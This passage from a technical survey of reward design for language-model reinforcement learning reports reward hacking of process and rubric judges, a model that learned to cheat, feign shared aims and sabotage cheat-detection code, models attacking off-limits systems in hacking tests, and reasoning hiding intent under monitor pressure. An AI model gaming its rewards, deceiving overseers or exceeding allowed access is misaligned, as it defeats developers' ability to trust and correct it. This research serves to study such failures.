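Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain depended on wording by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed so low during training. The problems were also so hard for a policy of this size that it had little chance to earn reward by solving them.

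When the reward was the lowest step score from a Qwen process reward model, the policy learned to write one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. An earlier test by Tiwari and colleagues had not revealed this weakness. They searched for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, they raised the Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, but the search failed against the Qwen model.

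Policies trained on other process rewards have learned similar shortcuts. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports completions that plan without solving anything or put the whole solution into one step, as well as irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday". The irrelevant replies earn reward because the scorer rates each step without information on whether more steps follow.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found that the policy stopped giving trivial replies when the scorer was trained on machine-generated step labels instead of human ones, but it then learned to write its entire solution as a single step. *PAPO* (2026) used a language model to grade the reasoning. After 1,000 training steps with only this reward, Qwen2.5-7B solved 2.4% of OlympiadBench. On harder problems, its completions were two to three times as long as those of a model trained on final answers, and they drifted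 off topic while still looking like mathematics.

### Combining step scores with an answer check

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, uses the process reward model only when every completion in a group has a wrong answer. This initially happened on 45.6% of MATH prompts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. When a group has both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses only the answer check. The table shows the effect of this gate separately from that of giving each step its own advantage, with averages taken over six mathematics benchmarks.

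| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B | Average, 1.5B | Average, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 71.1% | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Process, one number per completion | 31.2% | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Process, separate steps | 67.7% | 21.7% | – |
| Final answer, with one process number if all fail | 71.0% | 26.7% | – |
| Final answer, with separate steps if all fail (VeriGate) | 72.1% | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Either change prevents most of the collapse, but only the gated versions do better than the final-answer reward. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12%, but in absolute terms VeriGate improves on the final-answer reward by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark.

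Agrawal and colleagues also prove that shifting or rescaling all the step sums in a group leaves VeriGate's advantages unchanged. This invariance does not explain VeriGate's resistance to hacking, because the process-only reward that failed has the same invariance under GRPO's ordinary normalization.

*PAPO* compares process scores only among completions with correct answers, so it can lower the reward for a correct answer with poor reasoning without rewarding wrong answers for neat presentation. The process score affects a group only if at least two completions are correct, which was true of about 30% of groups early in training and 70% later.

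Neither design updates the process reward model during training. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME, a 2025 method that does, for the finding that a fixed model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Updating the model addresses this problem, which VeriGate's gate leaves unsolved because VeriGate still depends on the process reward model for the hardest prompts.

### Rewarding sub-answers and tidy solutions

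SCOPE-RL has two stages. The first uses its sub-question rewards only for problems where fewer than half of the completions are correct. Correct sub-answers can earn half of the reward, and the final answer earns the other half if all the sub-answers are correct.

The second stage returns to the original problems. Wrong answers earn 0. For correct ones, a language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error, and the reward is

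$$r = u \times \prod_k (1-\lambda_k s_k) \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha \ln(N+1)}$$

where *u* is the share of useful steps, $s_k$ is the share of steps with each of the other labels, and *N* is the number of steps. The coefficients $\lambda_k$ and α set the strength of the penalties. A short solution earns little unless its steps are useful.

The table shows average accuracy and completion length for Qwen3-8B after training on two problem sets.

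| Reward | DAPO-Math | Big-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.8%, 6,936 tokens | 53.6%, 8,228 tokens |
| First stage | 65.9%, 6,948 tokens | 62.4%, 6,245 tokens |
| Both stages | 66.4%, 5,815 tokens | 64.8%, 5,994 tokens |

Most of the accuracy gain came from the sub-answers, which a rule can check. The language model's labels added 0.5 and 2.4 points and made the solutions shorter. Using both rewards from the start of training gave only 61.0% on DAPO-Math, perhaps because the step labels have little effect until the policy gets enough answers right.

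This experiment also provides some evidence on readability. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, one from SCOPE-RL and one from GRPO with a final-answer reward. They preferred SCOPE-RL's solution for conciseness in 72% of pairs, for clarity in 65.5% and for logical coherence in 59.5%. Because every solution was correct, the comparison can't show whether the clearer style would make a wrong solution more convincing.

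### Grading solutions against a rubric

A rubric can list what a sound solution to a particular problem must contain. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such rubrics to penalize solutions that jump to a correct result without deriving it. They suspected that the model often remembered the answer. When it had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of problems where the solution reached the correct answer but had other flaws.

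Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a rubric for each problem and trained a smaller model to score solutions against it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, once with rubric scores and once with final-answer rewards. On AIME 2024, at least one of 1,024 samples had both a correct answer and sound reasoning 62.6% of the time with the rubric reward, compared with 26.7% with the final-answer reward. Unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, and the solutions became longer.

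Gemini also judged whether the reasoning in these tests was sound, so the policy may have learned to satisfy Gemini in particular. This is less likely because, in manual checks, Gemini agreed well with experts and did not favour the rubric-trained model.

Xie and colleagues use rubrics that GPT-5 derived from correct and flawed solutions, and link each rubric item to a single step. They compare a step's rubric score with the scores of the same-numbered step in the other completions, then add the result to the advantage from the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

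| Reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer (DAPO) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score per solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

Without the comparison of steps across completions, the smaller model's average fell to 56.8% and its solutions shrank to a single step. The comparison is crude, however, because the third step of one solution may do something very different from the third step of another.

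Xie and colleagues attribute repetitive self-correction to the model hacking the single rubric score. By their measure, the share of completions that looped fell from 56.8% before training to 48.1% after training with that score and 26.5% after training with separate step scores. The number of self-correction phrases per completion is better evidence of hacking, because it rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with the single score and 14.8 with step scores.

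Proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, so the reward has to depend on the whole argument. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model, was developed using a language model to grade complete proofs. If a proof is in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. But Gupta and Joshi point out that the program certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

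### When rubric judges give credit for the wrong things

The most detailed studies of rubric hacking cover medical and scientific answers rather than reasoning steps, but a judge grading a chain of thought against a rubric could make the same mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 iterations, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. They counted the judge's decision on a criterion as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

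| Judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical trend with GPT-4o-mini was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answers never stated, or gave credit for a related topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

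A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A mathematics rubric that rewards checking the result but doesn't penalize false statements would have the same imbalance.

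*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a related failure, in which judges give high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) cites work on rubrics that add up criteria independently, so a completion can earn credit for a later criterion without meeting the earlier one that criterion depends on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits criteria at random during training to make shortcuts less reliable.

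A bias in the judge does not always lead to reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight known biases in judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

### Training for faithful reasoning

A grader that reads only the text can't tell whether the reasoning is faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead trains models so that information from the prompt has to pass through the chain of thought to reach the answer. In experiments with arithmetic hints, code repair with an exploitable reward, and competition mathematics, this made shortcuts and reward hacking more visible in the reasoning. Making reward hacking visible doesn't by itself stop it, but it gives developers a chance to correct the reward.

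*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studies flawed rewards that score only the final output. Its method trains a policy with the flawed reward and compares completions from different stages of training to infer what the reward favours. It then repeats the training with a description of the reward in the prompt. If the description is good, the policy gets more reward when its reasoning discusses the reward, which makes the reasons for its outputs easier to see. The developer does not need to know the flaw in advance, but the method requires a second training run.

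### The case for and against rewarding reasoning

Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable to a monitor can change what the policy writes without changing what it does. This is the main argument for leaving the chain of thought unrewarded if people want to use it as evidence about a model's behaviour. There is also a practical argument, since a reliable answer check is harder to fool than a process reward model or rubric judge and takes less compute to run. But leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't guarantee that it will be faithful. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a flawed reward for the answer can also affect the reasoning.

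The case for rewarding reasoning is strongest when the reasoning is part of the product. A student who copies a solution needs each step to be valid, and a proof must have no gaps. Reasoning rewards can also help on problems that the policy rarely solves. If a developer can divide such a problem into questions with known answers, a rule can check the sub-answers.

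## Combining rewards, and effects on behaviour that the reward does not measure

GRPO turns one number per completion into an advantage, so a developer who wants answers to be both correct and polite has to combine two scores. How they combine the scores determines what the policy learns from a completion that meets only one of the two aims. Training can also change behaviour that neither score measures.

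### Sums, products and gates

Suppose the policy samples four answers to a mathematics question, one for each combination of correct or wrong and polite or rude. One scorer returns 1 for a correct answer and another returns 1 for a polite one. The table shows the advantages under four rules.

| Rule | Correct, polite | Correct, rude | Wrong, polite | Wrong, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
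| Sum, correctness counted twice | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Product | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Gate: politeness counts only if correct | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With a plain sum, a rude correct answer scores the same as a polite wrong one. Giving correctness a larger weight makes the correct answer score higher. The product reinforces only the answer that is both correct and polite, and it penalizes a rude correct answer as much as a rude wrong one. The gate keeps both correct answers above both wrong ones, but it doesn't distinguish a polite wrong answer from a rude one.

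Products and gates also leave more groups without a training signal. If a policy is correct 20% of the time and polite half the time, independently, 43% of groups of eight contain no completion that is both correct and polite. Under the product, every completion in those groups scores 0. The gate does not penalise rudeness when all eight answers are wrong.

A sum still gives a signal in such a group, but only about politeness. Normalization cancels the weight on politeness, as it does with the small format weight in the reward by Xie and colleagues. The weights therefore affect how much each score counts only in groups where both scores vary.

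### Different rewards for different prompts

A developer can also apply each reward only to the prompts it suits, as the TARS and Jev experiments did by rewarding safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on others. Standard GRPO normalizes rewards separately for each prompt's group, so a reward of 10 for a safe reply and 1 for a correct sum does not give safety more weight. The mix of prompts matters more, as does how often each kind of prompt produces a tie, where every reply in the group gets the same reward. In the Jev experiments, 40% of the prompts were harmful, but so many of their groups tied under the 0/1 reward that only about 3% of all groups gave the policy any training signal about harmful requests.

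### Normalizing each reward before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed normalizing each reward within the group, then adding the results and rescaling the sums across the whole batch. Hugging Face offers this in TRL as the `normalize_then_sum` option.

The argument for the change is that adding the rewards before normalizing them discards information. In a group of two, ordinary GRPO gives a completion the same advantage whether it scores higher than the other on both rewards or on only one. With GDPO, the advantage is twice as large when it scores higher on both, before the batch rescaling. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish between two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum.

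But GDPO doesn't separate every such pair. In the example with four answers, it gives +2, 0, 0 and −2 before rescaling, so the two mixed answers still tie. It also fails to separate the three completions in the paper's own example, which score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The paper says that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel out.

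When GDPO breaks a tie, it gives the larger advantage to the rarer success. Suppose one of four answers is correct but rude, two are wrong but polite, and the last is wrong and rude. Summing the rewards gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct answer +0.73 and the polite ones +0.42, because correctness is rarer in this group. If politeness were rarer, a polite wrong answer would get the larger advantage.

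GDPO rescales toxicity scores to the same scale as correctness, which can cause trouble when the scores barely differ. Suppose two correct answers have non-toxicity scores of 0.987 and 0.988, and two wrong ones have 0.989 and 0.990. In a plain sum, these differences hardly matter next to correctness. With GDPO, the advantages become about −0.34, +0.55, −0.55 and +0.34, so the first correct answer ranks below the second wrong one because its non-toxicity score is 0.003 lower.

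### What the comparisons found

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, gave 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format.

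They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with rewards for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table compares giving the length reward to every short answer with giving it only to short answers that are correct. The last two columns are unweighted averages over five benchmarks, including the AIME competition.

| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy | Answers over the limit |
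|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| Any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| Any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| Short and correct | GRPO | 53.3% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| Short and correct | GDPO | 57.7% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

Rewarding brevity regardless of correctness made the model worse at the hardest problems. When only correct answers could earn the brevity reward, the model wrote longer answers, but its average accuracy improved only when GDPO was also used. On programming problems with three rewards, models trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as those trained with GRPO, and their code had slightly fewer bugs.

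Changing the weights had much less effect than adding the gate. Without the gate, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. In training curves for a smaller model, the policy earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy maximizes an easy reward first, almost regardless of its weight. With the gate in place, however, lowering the weight steadily loosened the length limit.

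Other evidence on normalizing first is mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward for format and clustered answers with one for the model's own certainty. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed at its peak when each reward was normalized separately but gradually fell when they were combined directly. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried a similar method with five rewards on a search agent, and none of the four versions beat a single gated reward. One crashed and another ran out of memory, so the failures may be due as much to the implementation as to the method.

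### Rewards that overlap

Verma blames correlation between the rewards. Correlated rewards can distort priorities, because adding them counts any shared quality more than once. Suppose the four-answer example had a second politeness scorer that always agreed with the first. The totals would become 3, 1, 2 and 0, so the polite wrong answer would now score higher than the rude correct one. Normalizing each reward before adding them doesn't change this order.

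In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) remove the correlation between rewards before adding them. On tool calling with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their method reached a training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's with three rewards and 3.9% higher with four, and its reward was higher in all ten pairs of runs. Despite the higher training reward, accuracy on new problems was no better, and with four rewards it was 3 points lower.

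The correction can make a reward's weight negative, which trains the policy to lower that reward. With initial weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the second reward once the correlation between the two rewards exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the correctness and format rewards were nearly identical, the policy learned to break the format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Adding safety to other aims

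Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained Qwen2.5 models on the equal-weight sum of four scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. One small reward model produced all four scores, and the prompts were attempts to elicit harmful output. Every score rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safety rose most (from 0.62 to 0.82) and meaningfulness least (from 0.72 to 0.75). Three people blindly compared 100 pairs of answers from the original and trained versions of this model. They preferred the trained version in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

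How much over-refusal the training caused is unclear because the test contained no ordinary requests. In one of the paper's examples of improvement, the trained model refuses to discuss how a fictional agent might get past facial recognition. The original model had answered in general terms and mentioned countermeasures.

Li and colleagues also trained the smallest model with a reward model that predicted only the combined score. The trained model became slightly safer than with four scores, but it refused more often and its meaningfulness fell by 0.02. They take this as evidence for scoring the four aims separately. But GRPO received a single number in both runs, so any difference must come from how well each reward model estimated that number. The paper presents GRPO as needing less computation than PPO but reports no PPO run for comparison.

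### Paying for good writing only when the facts hold

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to combine faithfulness with writing quality. A judge model marks any passage that the source document doesn't support. If it marks nothing, the reward is 1 plus a writing score. Otherwise, the reward is the negative of the share of text marked, and the writing score doesn't count. Training begins mostly with creative writing and gradually shifts to summaries and questions about documents.

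The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. The first two columns show how often the judge found a hallucination, and the last two give its scores on a benchmark of open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Hallucinations, summaries | Hallucinations, questions | Creative writing | Hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Hallucination only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
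| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8 | 5.6 |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5 | 12.4 |

Training on either reward alone made the model worse at what that reward did not measure. Training on the writing reward alone more than tripled the hallucinations in summaries, and the model's completions kept getting longer. Training on the hallucination reward alone produced short, cautious answers and nearly halved the writing score. HARPO improved on the original model in every column. Compared with a simple average of the two rewards, it had fewer hallucinations in summaries and did better on general prompts, but did slightly worse in the other two columns.

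The gate may not have caused the improvement. When Yu and colleagues used the gate but mixed the prompts in random order, 4.1% of summaries contained hallucinations and the creative score was 23.7. Both results were worse than with the simple average, as were the results on questions about documents. The order of the prompts may therefore matter more than the gate, unless the run with the simple average used the same schedule. Yu and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the judge that counted hallucinations had also supplied the reward.

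### Mathematics training and unanswerable questions

A reward for correct answers can make a model less likely to say that a question has no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and then tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. They used PPO instead of GRPO, but the incentive comes from the reward. "I don't know" earned 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing could not lower the reward.

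To remedy this, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on these problems. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions and its unweighted average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training, and the second is for training that included the unanswerable problems.

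| Model | Declined, mathematics | Declined, factual | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

The remedy worked for three of the four models and lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model did not learn to decline until 30% of the problems were unanswerable, perhaps because it rarely sampled a refusal at first.

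The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't establish that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, which is how Song and colleagues interpret them. The accuracy figures show that the models still attempt solvable mathematics problems, but there are no such figures for answerable factual questions. Some training problems also reinforced the wrong behaviour, since a manual check found that about 13% of o3-mini's versions were not properly unanswerable.

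Later work changes the reward as well as the data. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives a moderate reward for answering "I don't know" to mathematics problems and reports fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly for larger models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead rewards efficient reasoning.

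### Effects on safety and general conduct

A correctness reward doesn't measure whether the policy still refuses harmful requests, and with TRL's default of no KL penalty, nothing in the objective preserves that behaviour. There is little direct evidence on what happens to it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. Distillation is supervised training on another model's outputs, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a correctness reward.

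Reward hacking can lead a model to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tasks it was trained on. In 2025, Anthropic reported on a model that was given descriptions of ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained on tasks where the cheats worked. After learning to cheat, it sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, and it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts corrected its behaviour in chats but not when it worked as an agent.

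The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes. Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour arose partly because the model treated cheating as forbidden. The experiments with flawed mathematics checkers measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether a policy that writes "python" to fool a checker would also misbehave more widely.

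### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained copies of one model, each on a different one of the four kinds of reward, and tested every copy for toxicity, factuality, correctness and reasoning quality. That experiment would show most directly how each reward affects a model.

HARPO comes close to a direct comparison of these rewards, because it tests the hallucination-only and writing-only models on the same measures. But the two models were trained on different prompts, and writing quality isn't one of the four reward targets in this report. Mang and colleagues compared rubric rewards with final-answer rewards and checked both answers and reasoning, but not toxicity or factuality.

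Side effects measured in separate studies can't fill the gap. The three-valued factuality reward lowered Llama's accuracy on general reasoning tasks, while the guard-only safety reward barely changed Qwen3-4B's mathematics score. However, these runs differ in model, data and length of training.

A proper comparison would keep all of these fixed, use scorers that were not used in training, and repeat each run several times, since runs with the same safety reward have produced very different results. The hardest requirement is a set of prompts on which all four rewards vary, because a toxicity scorer would give almost the same score to every solution to an algebra problem, and an answer checker cannot grade a reply to an insult.

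## What developers report about the rewards they use

Most of the experiments described so far trained models with at most 32 billion parameters. Companies that train much larger models publish technical reports and system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards at release. Some also describe the rewards used in training. One of the most detailed is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January and published in revised form in *Nature* that September.

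### Two rules for R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from DeepSeek-V3-Base without the usual supervised training on worked examples. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms. The accuracy term compared the final answer with the answer key, or ran code against test cases. The format term checked that the reasoning was between the required markers, but neither term assessed the content of the reasoning.

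DeepSeek used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken more compute. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also objected to process reward models because a single step in general reasoning is hard to define and hard to judge. In later experiments by Tiwari and colleagues, process rewards rose sharply while accuracy stayed near zero, which supports DeepSeek's decision.

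Each training step used 16 completions for each of 32 questions. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy, so the KL penalty slowed the policy's drift without keeping it close to the original model.

Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Completions grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek did not reward length or self-correction. Accuracy and length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on completion length to 65,536 tokens.

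Memorization is a less likely explanation here than for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, because R1-Zero also solved 88.1% of the problems from a 2024 Chinese olympiad that postdates the base model's training data. But DeepSeek doesn't report a control run with random or format-only rewards, so some of the rise from 15.6% may come from learning to finish an answer in the required format.

### The language-consistency reward

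R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The base model had learned mostly from text in those languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward in any mixture of them. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a third term to the reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and all completions have the right format. A correct completion with 60% of its words in the target language then gets 1.6 from accuracy and language, and a wrong one entirely in that language gets 1.0. Correctness still matters more than language in a group with both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, the language term, like the small format reward, determines which completions score higher.

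DeepSeek tested the effect of its language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same with the reward, while coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores because people find the consistent output easier to read. The effect on the full-sized model's scores is unknown.

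These results fit the experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker that rejected English answers made a Qwen policy switch to Chinese. A policy readily changes its language if the reward favours the change or doesn't penalize it.

### Preference and safety rewards in the final stage

DeepSeek first gave R1 supervised training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran GRPO with the rule-based and language rewards. It then ran supervised training on a broader set of examples, followed by a second round of GRPO. The table shows percentages after each stage. For the last two rows, a language model judged answers to open-ended requests.

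| | R1-Zero | First supervised stage | First GRPO stage | Second supervised stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
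| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

In the last stage, rules still scored responses to reasoning problems, and two trained reward models scored everything else. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and it scored only the final answer. The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well as the answer. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored its responses.

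DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because training with them for longer led to reward hacking. In its example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar decline with rubric rewards. DeepSeek describes scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable scorer as an open problem.

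The final stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points and the Arena-Hard score by 16.7. DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so Arena-Hard is not an independent test of this reward. Human votes are better evidence, though they reflect the whole training process and not just the preference reward. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, R1 shared first place in January 2025 after an adjustment for style.

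The Chinese SimpleQA score fell by 3.2 points in the same stage, while the English score rose by 5.2. A safety reward may have taught the model to refuse more questions, or the model may have given more wrong answers. The published figures give only the share of correct answers, so they can't show which happened. They also can't show whether R1-Zero's correctness reward made it guess more often, as Song and colleagues found for smaller models.

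### What recent system cards disclose

OpenAI's system cards describe behaviour at length but rewards only briefly. The *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, names OpenAI's approach to safety training, "safe-completions". It also reports that GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers a request, is trained on users' decisions to switch models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness.

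OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains reinforcement learning for the language models themselves in one general paragraph, which also appears in the GPT-5.5 card. It gives no reward formula or weights and names no scorer. The card's hallucination section reports that Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for errors, but does not link the improvement to a reward.

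According to the card, training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. To test whether this carries over to new situations, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second copy of the solution in a system the models had no permission to attack. OpenAI had not built training tasks to match this test. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits system in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

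The UK's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it put Astra in simulated hacking exercises with internet access that seemed to be accidental. Astra went beyond the intended targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ. The penalties may have trained it to stay within clear boundaries more reliably than implied ones.

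OpenAI also adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the rubric's criteria. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 on the version for clinicians, and 2.99 points on the main version. Training a policy on uncorrected rubric scores would likewise favor longer answers.

### Policies on rewarding the chain of thought

OpenAI reported in March 2025 that strongly supervising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. In the accompanying paper, *CoT Monitoring*, a language model read another model's reasoning during programming tasks and flagged reward hacking. Adding this monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned as long as the optimization was light. OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning of its most advanced models, so that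 monitors could still rely on that reasoning.

In a December 2025 addition to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. DeepSeek, by contrast, used the reasoning to compute both the language and safety rewards for R1. As of autumn 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said publicly whether they train on the chain of thought.

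Both OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed departures from their policies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's admissions. A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a far smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid such exposure. This seems inconsistent with the word "continued" in the Opus 4.5 card.

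The mistake is easy to make with GRPO code, because a judge that receives whole completions also reads the reasoning unless the developer removes it. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all samples contain reasoning, the chance that none of those 100 do is about 1 in 4,000. This check would almost certainly miss the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than one sample in 10,000. A more sensitive test changes only the reasoning in many completions and checks whether the reward changes.

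### How much accidental grading matters

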